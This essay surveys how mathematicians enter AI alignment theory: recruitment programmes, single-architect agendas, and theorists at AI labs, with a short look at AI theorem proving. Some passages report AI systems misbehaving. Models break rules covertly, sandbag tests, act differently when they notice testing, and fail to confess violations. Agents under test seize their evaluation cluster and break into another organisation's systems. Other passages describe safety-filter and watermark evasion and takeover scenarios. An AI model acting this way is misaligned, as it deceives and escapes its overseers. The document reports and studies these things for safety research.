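Good average performance is enough for a translation system that garbles one sentence in 10,000, because its users can correct the mistakes and nobody gains much by searching for the sentences that cause them. Developers need a worst-case argument when an opponent can choose the input, or when they could not recover from a single failure.

Suppose a filter lets through one in a million harmful prompts sent at random. An attacker with software that tries ten million will find about ten that work, and anyone who copies one of them can then get past the filter every time. Attackers can likewise find and reuse hidden backdoors and flaws in software, even if random use rarely triggers them. But a worst-case guarantee may be impossible, as Goldwasser and her colleagues showed for filters on some models.

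The primes show the same difference between average and worst case. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, almost all runs of slightly more than (ln x)² numbers contain about the expected number of primes, as Soundararajan explains. Cramér's prediction is therefore reliable for a run picked at random, but not for one picked by an opponent, who can use Maier's proof to look for exceptions just after multiples of P.

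Rare accidents fall between these cases because nobody chooses the input, but an ordinary average can hide the failures that matter. One of ARC's proposals, in the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is to adjust an explanation of a network to focus on rare cases.

ARC's work is only partly aimed at the worst case, although Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* classifies it as worst-case. ARC wants its estimates to be accurate for every possible setting of a network's weights, including those of a deceptive model, but each estimate is an average over a stated distribution of inputs. Even if a developer accurately estimated that a model causes a catastrophe on one in a trillion random inputs, an attacker who knew the right input could cause one on the first try.

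## How mathematicians are recruited, and whether agendas can absorb them

An alignment programme needs people who can meet its standard of proof, and by 2026 some mathematicians were asking how to help. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician recalls explaining the danger from AI to colleagues in 2025 and getting only incredulous stares. A year later, colleagues still stared but also asked, "So what should I do now?", and the mathematician had no good answer.

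Most current routes into the field are less than three years old, so there is much better evidence about who gets in than about what they go on to do. Besides a place on a course, newcomers need someone to explain the problems, suggest a first project and judge the result, and for some of these programmes only a handful of people can do that.

### Asking professors, and asking Terence Tao

MIRI was the first to recruit mathematicians, mainly through its cheap workshops. Some early collaborators, including Paul Christiano, went on to lead their own programmes, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate a success rate. Established academics were harder to attract. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had "extensively verified" that paying university professors to work on problems that don't interest them doesn't particularly work, though he gave no figures.

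Yudkowsky wrote "We'd absolutely pay him if he showed up" in reply to a suggestion about Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA and one of the best-known living mathematicians. But he added that his advisers always said nobody at Tao's level would work on a dull problem for money. In 2022 a user named P. quoted this exchange on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment theory first appears. People had discussed recruiting Tao several times, and P. wanted to know whether anyone had asked him. P. posted a draft email and gave readers until 23 June to object.

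Many did. One thought the draft was pushy, because it told Tao that alignment was "very very important" without giving him a reason to trust the sender's judgement. It also linked to introductory courses when Tao would want technical arguments. Another reader pointed out that cranks constantly tell Tao on his blog how to spend his time, and that he would probably take the email for more of the same. Several preferred to contact him through people he knew. A reader who uses random matrices to study AI systems suggested sending Tao a problem about them, since he has written a book on the subject. Others would have started with young researchers who had done impressive work but were less busy and less famous.

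P. then heard that someone with a much better chance would try to contact Tao, and turned to other names. When a later reader asked for news, nobody reported a result. The discussion therefore doesn't establish that Tao refused, or even that he received an invitation.

One reader doubted Yudkowsky's advisers, citing two examples. Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve a famous problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, left an associate professorship at MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. The Chinese technology company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists, though the reader didn't know whether they worked on applied problems. These cases show that top mathematicians do change employers, but not how much the money mattered. The reader also recommended approaching the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who had already said he might spend a year on alignment. Aaronson soon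 announced that he would do so at OpenAI.

People continued to focus on recruiting Tao after the email. A commenter on *Terry Tao is hosting an AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* complained of hearing about plans to recruit him several times a year, with no explanation except that "he's famous for being very smart." Aaronson's case suggests that it is better to approach theorists who have already shown some interest.

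### Courses for people who know the mathematics

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, mostly recruits people who are not famous. It began with a 2024 conference in Berkeley, where it expected more than 100 researchers. Tickets were free, and the speakers included Scott Garrabrant, Daniel Murfet, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, so a newcomer could meet the leaders of several agendas in one week. After a second conference in 2025, it planned a third for August 2026 with 150 to 200 people, according to Iliad's *Announcing*. Participants can propose and lead their own sessions, which makes it easier for an outsider to present an idea.

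A conference is too short to train anyone, so Iliad also helped run a six-week residency. According to Effective Altruism's *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, mathematicians and physicists worked with mentors on a research proposal and received $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. The residency was the pilot for a taught course called the Intensive and a research fellowship, both of which Iliad launched in 2026.

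The Intensive usually lasts four weeks. The first one covered a new topic each day for 20 days, including singular learning theory, agent foundations, debate and heuristic arguments, so students could compare the formal programmes before committing to one. They received $5,000 for travel and housing. Iliad took 16 of about 40 applicants in April 2026. It selected mainly for mathematical expertise, but an organiser told someone who had taken university calculus and probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that this would probably have been enough in April. Competition may have increased since then.

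The fellowship is more selective. Fellows spend about three months on research with a mentor, and Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists the pay as $6,000 a month. Iliad looks for the kind of person who would be doing a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but doesn't require the degree. Students who do very well in the Intensive can move on to the fellowship.

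Iliad has expanded quickly. It scheduled six Intensives for 2026, which will teach roughly 100 to 180 people in total if each takes 16 to 30. It also added three groups of fellows to the one already due to start in September, because it had many good applicants and believed little time was left. The first Intensive ended only in the spring, so Iliad had to plan most of this before anyone could know whether its students would become productive researchers. Iliad chooses applicants for these later programmes by "estimated mathematical strength", which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would consider the wrong quality to select for. Iliad has published its course materials, which about 20 contributors helped write, so applicants it turns down can still use them.

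Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, tests for something closer to what Benson-Tilsen has in mind. Applicants for its 2026 fellowship had two interviews and came up with possible projects in the second. Dovetail then paid them £200 to spend six to ten hours writing a proposal. A strong mathematician who could only solve problems posed by others would find this stage difficult.

ARIA funded Dovetail's ten-week fellowship for about four to six people, which paid £30 an hour, or about £12,000 for full-time work. Dovetail warns that people need roughly six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how its concepts relate to the research problems, which would leave a full-time fellow four weeks. It also says that big results on its questions seem to take longer than ten weeks, so it asks only for a write-up and encourages fellows to give a talk. Under the funding conditions, fellows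 had to live in Britain and finish by mid-August, and any extension depended on more money.

### Eight hundred applications

The UK's Alignment Project lets established academics try alignment without leaving their universities. AISI's *The Alignment Project* invites applications from experts and from people "just beginning to explore" the subject. Geoffrey Irving, who then led the work, looked for such people where theorists already talk to one another, by messaging users of the proof assistant Lean. He wrote in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) that a core aim was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people new to the area. AISI also organised an invitation-only conference in London that October and offered some travel support.

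UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. The maximum grant was £1 million, and the average was about £450,000 if the total was £27 million. Irving and his co-founders at Resolution put the total at £30 million. *Alex Holness-Tofts*, MATS's profile of the man who ran the project's strategy and operations, gives the same figure.

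The selection process gave newcomers some help. According to AISI's *How to apply*, the first stage needed only an expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI staff on their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would reduce risk, before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. A complexity theorist with a good idea but little knowledge of alignment could get advice from people who knew the field. However, the 60 projects also cover subjects such as economics, so they don't amount to 60 new theory groups. It is also too early to tell how many of the academics will stay.

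It is unclear when other academics will get the same chance. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. But by August AISI described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Part of the reason may be that Irving, Holness-Tofts and their colleague Jacob Pfau had by then helped to found Resolution. The more than 700 unsuccessful applications are evidence of interest that the field has not yet used, even if many were weak.

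### Resolution's money and its shortage of mentors

Resolution announced itself in June 2026 under the name Sequent, aiming to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded it a $160 million grant, of which $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Ten years earlier, the same funder had reviewed MIRI in detail before giving it a far smaller grant.

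The money gives Resolution a reason to hire quickly, but it says alignment organisations already have trouble finding experienced researchers for their founding teams, and it accepts that recruiting the same people may make this worse. So far its known researchers come largely from UK AISI, Timaeus and MIRI's former agent foundations team. Because they were already in the field, Resolution may reach 80 staff while adding far fewer than 80 people to alignment theory.

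Resolution also doesn't currently plan to recruit people who need substantial mentoring, and it worries that this will leave early-career researchers with fewer opportunities. Iliad alone could teach more than 100 people in 2026, while Resolution's target is at most 80 people, including engineers and operations staff. Most Iliad students will therefore need somewhere else to learn to do research. Resolution would like the field to create posts like university postdocs for young researchers with ideas of their own. Its grant includes a small budget for funding others, some of which could pay for such posts.

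Even qualified people may have to wait. In 2026 a mathematician leaving a postdoc in mathematical physics reported in an online discussion that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking applications. The team apparently had more than it could process, and Resolution had shifted its hiring managers' time to less developed areas. This is one person's account, and Resolution's two announcements neither confirm nor contradict it, since they date from when it was inviting theorists to apply. The account is consistent with the shortage of experienced researchers, because a small team can have hundreds of applicants and still find few who could work without supervision.

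If the account is right, better publicity would only attract more applicants without increasing the number who can be trained. For example, if a programme has five researchers who can each supervise two newcomers at a time, and a newcomer needs a year before working independently, it can take ten people in the first year, whether 50 apply or 500. It can grow after that only if some of those ten learn to supervise others. Short courses relieve the experts of some teaching, but they can't give each student individual criticism of a half-formed idea.

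### Learning a theory that one person invented

The shortage of supervisors is worst when a research programme's definitions, problems and direction come mostly from one person. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a useful example because she and her collaborators have tried many ways to bring people in.

The first full account of infra-Bayesianism appeared in 2020. According to its introduction, Kosoy "originated almost all of the ideas and theorems", while Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, filled in her proof sketches and wrote everything up. Appel had meant to turn Kosoy's scattered posts into one short explanation, but the original mathematics did not work, Kosoy found a better version, and the project took five months. Appel thought the result would not exist without both of them. The theory therefore depended from the beginning on a second mathematician who could understand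 an unfinished idea and check it.

Readers had a harder time with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa. Ordinary learning theory starts from probability distributions. The sequence replaces these with sets of objects called sa-measures, which also keep track of the reward an agent would have expected if events had gone differently. Each instalment builds on the definitions in the one before. Diffractor and Vanessa compared the series to a mathematics textbook, warned that nobody could read it in one sitting, and organised an online reading group. They also said that anyone with the right mathematical background would find plenty of work ready to start.

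In 2022 they offered to pay for help. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of posts on the theory, lists a March 2022 job offer for someone to help communicate it. A set of exercises and a series of videos for beginners followed in September. Other posts from 2022 advertised a job for a mathematician to work on the agenda and a prize with a "fast track" into research at ALTER, an Israeli non-profit. At least one outsider, a user called Lorxus, responded with a 12,000-word re-explanation of the theory in August 2023 and an entry for the prize the next month.

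The index lists at least eight attempts to explain infra-Bayesianism, written between 2021 and 2025. It also lists a 2023 contest in which Wentworth, who has his own theory of agents, offered $500 to anyone who could explain the subject in the language of game theory. Wentworth is used to difficult, unfinished mathematics, so if he wanted a translation, a graduate student would probably need one too.

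A later scheme started with more general knowledge. In 2025 a mathematician with a Stanford doctorate, who had worked with Kosoy for two years, taught an online course in learning theory. Applicants had to solve a set of problems. Those who got in paid $200, refundable if they attended, and spent about four hours a week on lectures, discussion and homework. *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course* mostly lists standard topics, such as how many examples a learner needs. Students could use these elsewhere even if they later rejected Kosoy's agenda, so taking the course was less risky than learning infra-Bayesianism first.

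The authors now advise beginners not to start with the 2020 series, because its notation is obsolete and they didn't design it for teaching. They recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which began to appear in 2025. The delay was partly because Appel kept finding simpler ways to understand the theory. One device that had looked like a "weird hack", for example, turned out to follow naturally from a more elegant version. He planned a textbook that he could keep updating. But anyone who had struggled through the first version now had to relearn parts of the subject, and for years only the people closest to Kosoy could easily tell which parts were out of date.

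These efforts produced contributors. Gelb went on to write about Newcomb's problem in a newer form of the theory, and a user called Yegreg did a short project at the training programme MATS in 2023 and wrote a long post on quantum mechanics a year later. The core team did not grow as much. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on the funding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher for about a year, but raised nothing. The team at the time consisted of Kosoy and Appel.

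It attracted no comments either, so there is no sign that donors had examined the mathematics and found it weak. They may have been unable to judge it. Kosoy reported that the team had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, funded by ARIA, MIRI and three other sources. Resolution's grant would cover spending at that rate for 400 years. Funders evidently have money for alignment theory, but a two-person group with its own mathematical language has trouble competing for it against an organisation with well-known founders.

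### How ARC became a team

ARC also began with one person's ideas. Its early work on "eliciting latent knowledge" was about how to make an AI system report what it knows. For example, a system that predicts what a security camera will show might know that a burglar has tampered with the camera, even if the picture looks normal. eregis, a physicist, understood the philosophical point but couldn't see what experiments to run on existing models.

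ARC's later target, an estimate at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing, was much easier for a visitor to work on. ARC gave eregis small problems that suited a background in statistical physics, and eregis was working on them within two weeks. The daily work was largely arguing at a whiteboard about concrete problems in combinatorics. ARC typically hires people after a ten-week research visit, which lets both sides find out whether they work well together. Anyone can also check whether a new method has failed, regardless of Christiano's opinion, by testing whether it is less accurate than sampling.

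ARC published this target in 2025, while Christiano was working for the US government. His colleagues could therefore develop the agenda without him in charge, which is a stronger sign of a working team than the number of staff. The comparison with Kosoy isn't entirely fair, since ARC had more money and a founder already prominent in AI. Solving an assigned problem also doesn't show that a visitor could choose the next one.

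Kosoy's recent work has moved in the same direction. Her 2025 paper with Appel improved on a known regret bound, and a learning theorist with no interest in alignment can verify that this is an advance. An outside expert couldn't conclude from the paper that the agenda will lead to aligned AI, but a newcomer could get a useful opinion on a piece of work from someone other than Kosoy.

Other single-architect agendas differ in how much a newcomer can test alone. Wentworth's work on natural abstractions is about whether different minds tend to learn the same high-level concepts. A student can look for shared concepts in two trained networks without accepting the rest of his theory. Tamsin Leake's QACI is a proposal to write an AI system's goal as a formula that refers to the answers a person would give to certain questions. It would probably be harder to divide among researchers, because most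 of its parts are useful only if the whole formula works.

### One judge or several

When only the person who created an agenda is competent to judge work on it, nobody else can easily tell a newcomer's mistake from a fault in the theory. Kosoy's funding bid lists the most likely ways the project could fail: she might not find a suitable researcher, the person she hired might lack the skill, or the direction they chose might not work out. It omits a fault in the agenda as a whole. Kosoy may have good reasons to think that unlikely, but a donor would want to hear it from someone who had learned the theory and had no stake in it.

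Such people are rare, because the work of learning a theory puts off those who don't already expect it to succeed. One exception was David Matolcsi, who published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in 2023 and then a separate post on the monotonicity principle in its physicalist version. Under this principle, an agent can never prefer that a computation not run, even if the computation amounts to someone's suffering. Matolcsi called this a problem, and two years later Marcus Ogren published a version of the theory designed to avoid the principle. Explaining a theory to outsiders is therefore useful for more than recruitment, because some of those who understand it will find its faults.

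Supporters of a single vision can point to the start of infra-Bayesianism, when Kosoy's new definition replaced all her earlier posts on the subject and included their ideas as special cases. A larger group that had already built on the earlier version might have been reluctant to abandon it. One person who understands the whole structure can also notice that changing one definition will simplify a theorem elsewhere, which is harder when ten people each know one part.

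Another defence is that newcomers' weaker judgement about what to work on might not matter if they follow the few who judge well, as people in most organisations do. Someone made this point in reply to Wei Dai, who suggests in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* that the people with the best strategic judgement noticed the risk from AI early, so average judgement falls as more people arrive. Dai answered that even the early arrivals were far from highly competent strategists. If he is right, newcomers who defer to an architect will inherit the architect's mistakes.

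Resolution is trying a compromise in which a handful of research directors will each control the direction, culture and hiring in their own area and report to Irving. Resolution's founders think small alignment teams succeed because of focus and opinionated leaders, but they also want the teams to exchange ideas much more often than separate organisations do. If superintelligence is three years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so only about six times before it arrives.

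Under this plan, a director in one area could question another director's work without first having to win an outsider's trust. But debate, singular learning theory and agent foundations use very different mathematics, so the directors will have to learn enough of each other's subjects to ask good questions. Because each director controls hiring, a mathematician who joins Resolution may still depend mainly on one person's judgement.

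## What established theorists have done in safety posts at AI labs

A theorist who joins an AI company answers to managers who also have products to sell, unlike one at Resolution, whose research director works only on alignment. But the company can offer unreleased models, the computing power to experiment on them, and some influence over how it trains the next one. Few established theorists have joined AI companies on these terms, though the complexity theorists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak both went to OpenAI.

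### Aaronson's watermark

Aaronson, best known for his work on the limits of quantum computers, announced in June 2022 that he would spend a year at OpenAI, on leave from the University of Texas at Austin, and ended up staying for two. His main project was a watermark, a signal hidden from readers that would let OpenAI recognise text its models had written, for instance in a student's essay or a propaganda campaign. The signal had to be added without making the writing worse.

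A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each candidate token i a probability pᵢ, and ordinary software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme replaces the draw with a choice that only looks random. From a secret key and the last few tokens, the software calculates a pseudorandom number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each candidate. It then chooses the candidate with the largest value of

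rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose the next word is "blue" with probability 0.75 or "grey" with probability 0.25, and their numbers are 0.6 and 0.8. "Blue" scores 0.6^(4/3), or about 0.51, and "grey" scores 0.8^4, or about 0.41. The software writes "blue", although "grey" had the larger number. It would have written "grey" if that word's number had been above about 0.84.

The formula is useful because each candidate still wins exactly as often as the model intended, if we treat the numbers as truly random.

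1. Candidate i scores below x when rᵢ is below x^(pᵢ). This has probability x^(pᵢ).
2. The probability that its score falls in a tiny interval of width dx at x is therefore pᵢ · x^(pᵢ − 1) dx.
3. The other candidates' probabilities add up to 1 − pᵢ, so they all score below x with probability x^(1 − pᵢ).
4. Multiplying these gives pᵢ dx, because the powers of x cancel. Adding this up from x = 0 to x = 1 gives pᵢ.

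The guarantee covers one choice at a time. If the same few tokens come up again, the software uses the same pseudorandom numbers and may repeat itself where an ordinary model would have varied its output.

Anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers for a finished text. The numbers for the chosen tokens average 0.5 in text written by a person and tend to be higher in watermarked text. If every token was a choice between two equally likely candidates, the average is 2/3. For 400 tokens written by a person, the average would typically be within about 0.014 of 0.5, so a value near 2/3 is overwhelming evidence of a watermark. (Aaronson's own test uses a logarithmic score, which gives extra weight to numbers close to 1.) But where only one continuation is possible, as in a famous quotation, the method leaves no signal.

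Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had not released a watermarking tool that had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough texts. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. OpenAI also said that people could remove the signal by having another model reword the text, and it worried about stigmatising people who use ChatGPT because English isn't their first language. Google DeepMind deployed a related scheme, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot, so the idea was practical enough for a large product.

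Aaronson's mathematics worked as he said it would, and OpenAI held the watermarking tool back mostly for reasons unrelated to the theorem. The project also shows that work done in a safety post can have little to do with alignment, since a watermark helps people trace a text to a model but doesn't make the model pursue what anyone intends.

Aaronson's work moved closer to alignment after he left OpenAI. Back in Austin, he started a group that applies theoretical computer science to alignment, with a grant from Coefficient Giving. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), which he wrote with John Dunbar, takes up ARC's idea that a striking property of a circuit should have an explanation. To apply this idea to neural networks, researchers need to know what an unremarkable network looks like. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that a wide random network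 gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when its neurons apply a nonlinear function whose average is zero on normally distributed inputs. The ReLU doesn't meet this condition because its average is positive, but it does if researchers subtract that average. Dunbar and Aaronson didn't need access to a company's models to prove this.

### Barak's experiments

Barak is a Harvard professor who helped to prove, in 2001, that no general method can scramble every program so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. Shortly before he went to OpenAI in 2024, he co-wrote *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), which shows that an attacker can defeat any watermarking scheme if they can judge a text's quality and make small random changes that often preserve it. The attacker makes many such changes and keeps only those that preserve the quality,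 eventually reaching a text of similar quality with no watermark.

His published safety work at OpenAI is mostly experimental. One example is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 and used on its reasoning models.

1. Developers write down safety rules and show them to a model along with a request. The model reasons about which rules apply, then answers.
2. A second model, which also sees the rules, selects the best examples.
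3. Developers remove the rules from the requests and train the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules for itself.
4. In further training, the second model rewards answers that comply.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, used a version of this method to reduce covert rule-breaking, such as hiding a mistake or doing badly on a test on purpose. In their tests, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model. Part of this drop occurred because the trained models realised more often that they were being tested.

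Barak also worked on "confessions", in which a model answers and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Developers reward the report only for honesty, and an admission doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

These methods came closer to deployed systems than anything in the five formal programmes, but they didn't solve the problem. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation, an episode that Christiano and Wiblin compare to an attempted AI takeover. It is hard to know how much Barak's background contributed to the methods, because the papers have many authors and don't depend on theorems.

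His views fit this kind of work. In his essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he argues that safety won't solve itself as models improve, and that an automated "AI scientist" won't solve it either. He doesn't think a model needs to love humanity. He wants "robust, reasonable compliance", meaning that a model follows its instructions and rules as a reasonable person would read them, even under pressure to do otherwise. Mathematicians would like a definition of "reasonable". He regards interpretability as neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, and he thinks people could survive one unaligned superintelligence if enough aligned systems opposed it. Yudkowsky would reject that last claim, and much of agent foundations rests on the fear that it is false.

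### Tsimerman's six weeks

Jacob Tsimerman's case attracted far more attention, but so far it is mostly about what he intends to do. When someone asked the four Fields Medal winners about their plans after the ceremony on 23 July 2026, Tsimerman replied that he was about to start work at OpenAI, according to Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026).

He had already written about the risks in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans into five categories. Critch and Tsimerman claimed that any such event must fall into at least one. In some of their scenarios nobody intends the result, as when AI systems indifferent to people crowd out food production. In others, AI agents turn on humanity, or countries use AI in wars of unprecedented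 destruction. They wrote the paper to build public support for prevention. A complete list of categories doesn't show how likely any of them is, and the paper is closer to advocacy than to the theorems Tsimerman is known for.

BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that Tsimerman told the Toronto Star that no issue today matters more than AI safety and that he could best work on it at a machine-learning lab. He wanted to find out what AI systems are doing internally, how to get them to cooperate with one another and with people, and how to prove that they aren't secretly plotting.

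In a New Scientist interview, reported in Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he said bluntly that developers ask a model to be nice, check whether it is, and more or less leave it there if it stays nice for long enough. He would rather build strict procedures that prevent a model from carrying out certain operations until some other condition holds. These resemble ARIA's gatekeeper, and he admitted that they were much easier to describe than to build. He also wanted governments and international bodies to examine every model before release, using tests that experts debate in public and keep updating, which would mean that his employer did not have the final say on whether its models were safe.

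The move was meant to be temporary. Globes described a leave of absence, and the podcast TOE (2026), which interviewed him ten days after the medal, called his departure from academia temporary, although BetaKit wrote that he was leaving the University of Toronto. On 8 September, about six and a half weeks after the announcement, news broke that he would be scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Accounts differ on whether he had begun at OpenAI. Jackson writes that he founded the institute instead of taking the job, while Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, writes that he took leave to work at the company. Neither describes any research he did there, so his case provides no evidence about what a mathematician can achieve in a lab post.

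MAISI keeps part of the original plan. It will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with the people who develop the most advanced models, and Tsimerman says it will collaborate with OpenAI and other labs. It has $10 million from Coefficient Giving and is looking for more. Be Giant reports that MAISI also plans to bypass academic peer review so that ideas appear quickly. Experts have found mistakes in alignment theory without formal review, but only because they volunteered their time. Three outside readers found the mistake in the prover-estimator preprint this way.

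### Irving's route out

Geoffrey Irving worked on debate at OpenAI and on production models at Google DeepMind, then left the AI labs to become chief scientist of UK AISI. He later co-founded Resolution.

Irving has distrusted a central assumption of the labs since 2018 or 2019. In those years, he told 80,000 Hours, he and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, sketched their disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would still behave well when scaled up. Irving thought this might fail once models passed human ability, because none of the training data comes from that range. He later saw a small example of good behaviour failing to carry over at DeepMind, where his team had trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, then trained it to write poetry as well. Sparrow still answered factual questions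 without racism, but it would write viciously racist poems. Today's models generalise better than Sparrow did, but Irving doesn't want to rely on that.

He joined the British government mainly to work on policy. AISI was close to national security agencies, and foreign governments sometimes listened to evidence from another government that they would have ignored from a non-profit. When he arrived, AISI was also less bureaucratic than DeepMind. He left for family reasons, so his departure isn't evidence against government work.

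Irving thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should make a similar move. He accepts that it would probably be bad if they all left. But the companies employ many safety researchers, so if one leaves, colleagues will pick up some of the work. A government or non-profit with few experienced people gains more from the same person. He thinks researchers overlook this because each sees their own agenda as irreplaceable.

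The argument is weaker for a theorist, who would have few similar colleagues at a company. Irving himself says the labs do hardly any theory, because experiments kept working for decades and researchers had little reason to try anything else. A lone theorist might therefore add something new, or might end up doing experiments like everyone around them, as Barak largely has.

### Access and its price

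Irving hopes Resolution can give companies a proof or small experiment in which one training method fails and another succeeds, so that they can try the better one at scale. But he acknowledges that much of a company's system may be hidden from Resolution because it is an outside organization. Someone inside the company could discover in a day that the assumptions behind the proof or experiment don't hold there.

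Access doesn't guarantee influence, though. Aaronson solved the problem he worked on, but OpenAI didn't release the tool after its survey suggested that users might leave. Barak's methods made models follow the company's rules more reliably, which helps both safety and business. These are only two cases, both at one company, so the pattern may be a coincidence, but a critic would predict it because a company has most reason to adopt safety work that improves its product.

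Critics also worry that safety work inside a lab speeds up AI. The best example is Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Rob Wiblin, who introduces Christiano's lectures, calls it a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. It made models better at following instructions and far easier to sell. Others might well have developed it a little later, so nobody knows how much it sped up AI. Proofs about idealised agents carry less of this risk, but labs also have the least use for them.

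A famous recruit can also lend a company credibility, whether or not the research succeeds. OpenAI announced that Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, was joining its safety team in the same month that its agents broke into another organisation's systems. The machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni complained instead that the job would waste Tsimerman: "It's like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager." Tsimerman showed some independence from his new employer. The following week he welcomed an open letter in which employees of AI companies called for American infrastructure that could pause or slow AI development.

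The complaint that mathematicians join labs without weighing the risks doesn't fit him either, since he had co-written a catalogue of ways AI could kill everyone. The complaint is about senior academics who join AI companies without having considered extinction, many of whom may not be going to safety teams. People who believe the main danger is misuse by criminals or hostile states have a fairly good reason to join a careful company. But if the main danger is that nobody can control the systems, joining could make things worse, and a mathematician who has never considered the question can't know which case applies.

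Irving also suspects that people who trust models to generalise well tend to stay at labs, while those who doubt it leave, so the remaining staff become steadily more optimistic. If so, labs would be a poor place to form an opinion, because a newcomer would hear mostly from the optimists who stayed. Irving himself left, and his account of the people who stayed may be selective too.

Some theorists now seek influence without taking a staff job. Christiano works mainly at ARC, but he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI. That gives him more formal authority than a researcher on a safety team would normally have, though no public record shows which decisions he has changed. Another group, largely from cryptography, has founded a non-profit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI). RESI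 aims to specify safety properties in advance and invent mechanisms that guarantee them, as cryptographers did for secret communication. It considers policy and regulation part of its work because companies would still have to adopt the results.

MAISI will try an arrangement between these two in its first semester, which starts in January 2027. Its professors will work alongside lab researchers for a few months without becoming employees, so how much they learn about real systems will depend on what the companies agree to show them.

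## Do human theorists still matter when AI systems prove theorems?

When MAISI's professors arrive at the AI companies in January 2027, they will work with models that can already do much of what professors trained for. Tsimerman expected AI systems to prove theorems better than people within two years. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and credited the company's model, Claude, with the crucial steps. Gowers had given the conjecture at least a 90% chance of being true, but nobody had proved it in 167 years.

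Theorists can draw opposite conclusions from AI theorem proving. If AI systems can find proofs and computers can check them, theory may be the part of alignment to automate first. But checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is about the right thing, and in alignment, judging that may be most of the work.

### From 722 manuscripts to 17 million lines

After the unit distance result in May, OpenAI described ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly produced by a model it had not made public. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000. They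 report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims full or partial results on about 9% of them.

Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them in less than a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and says OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt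 to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says he would treat this claim as unverified until other people can use the model.

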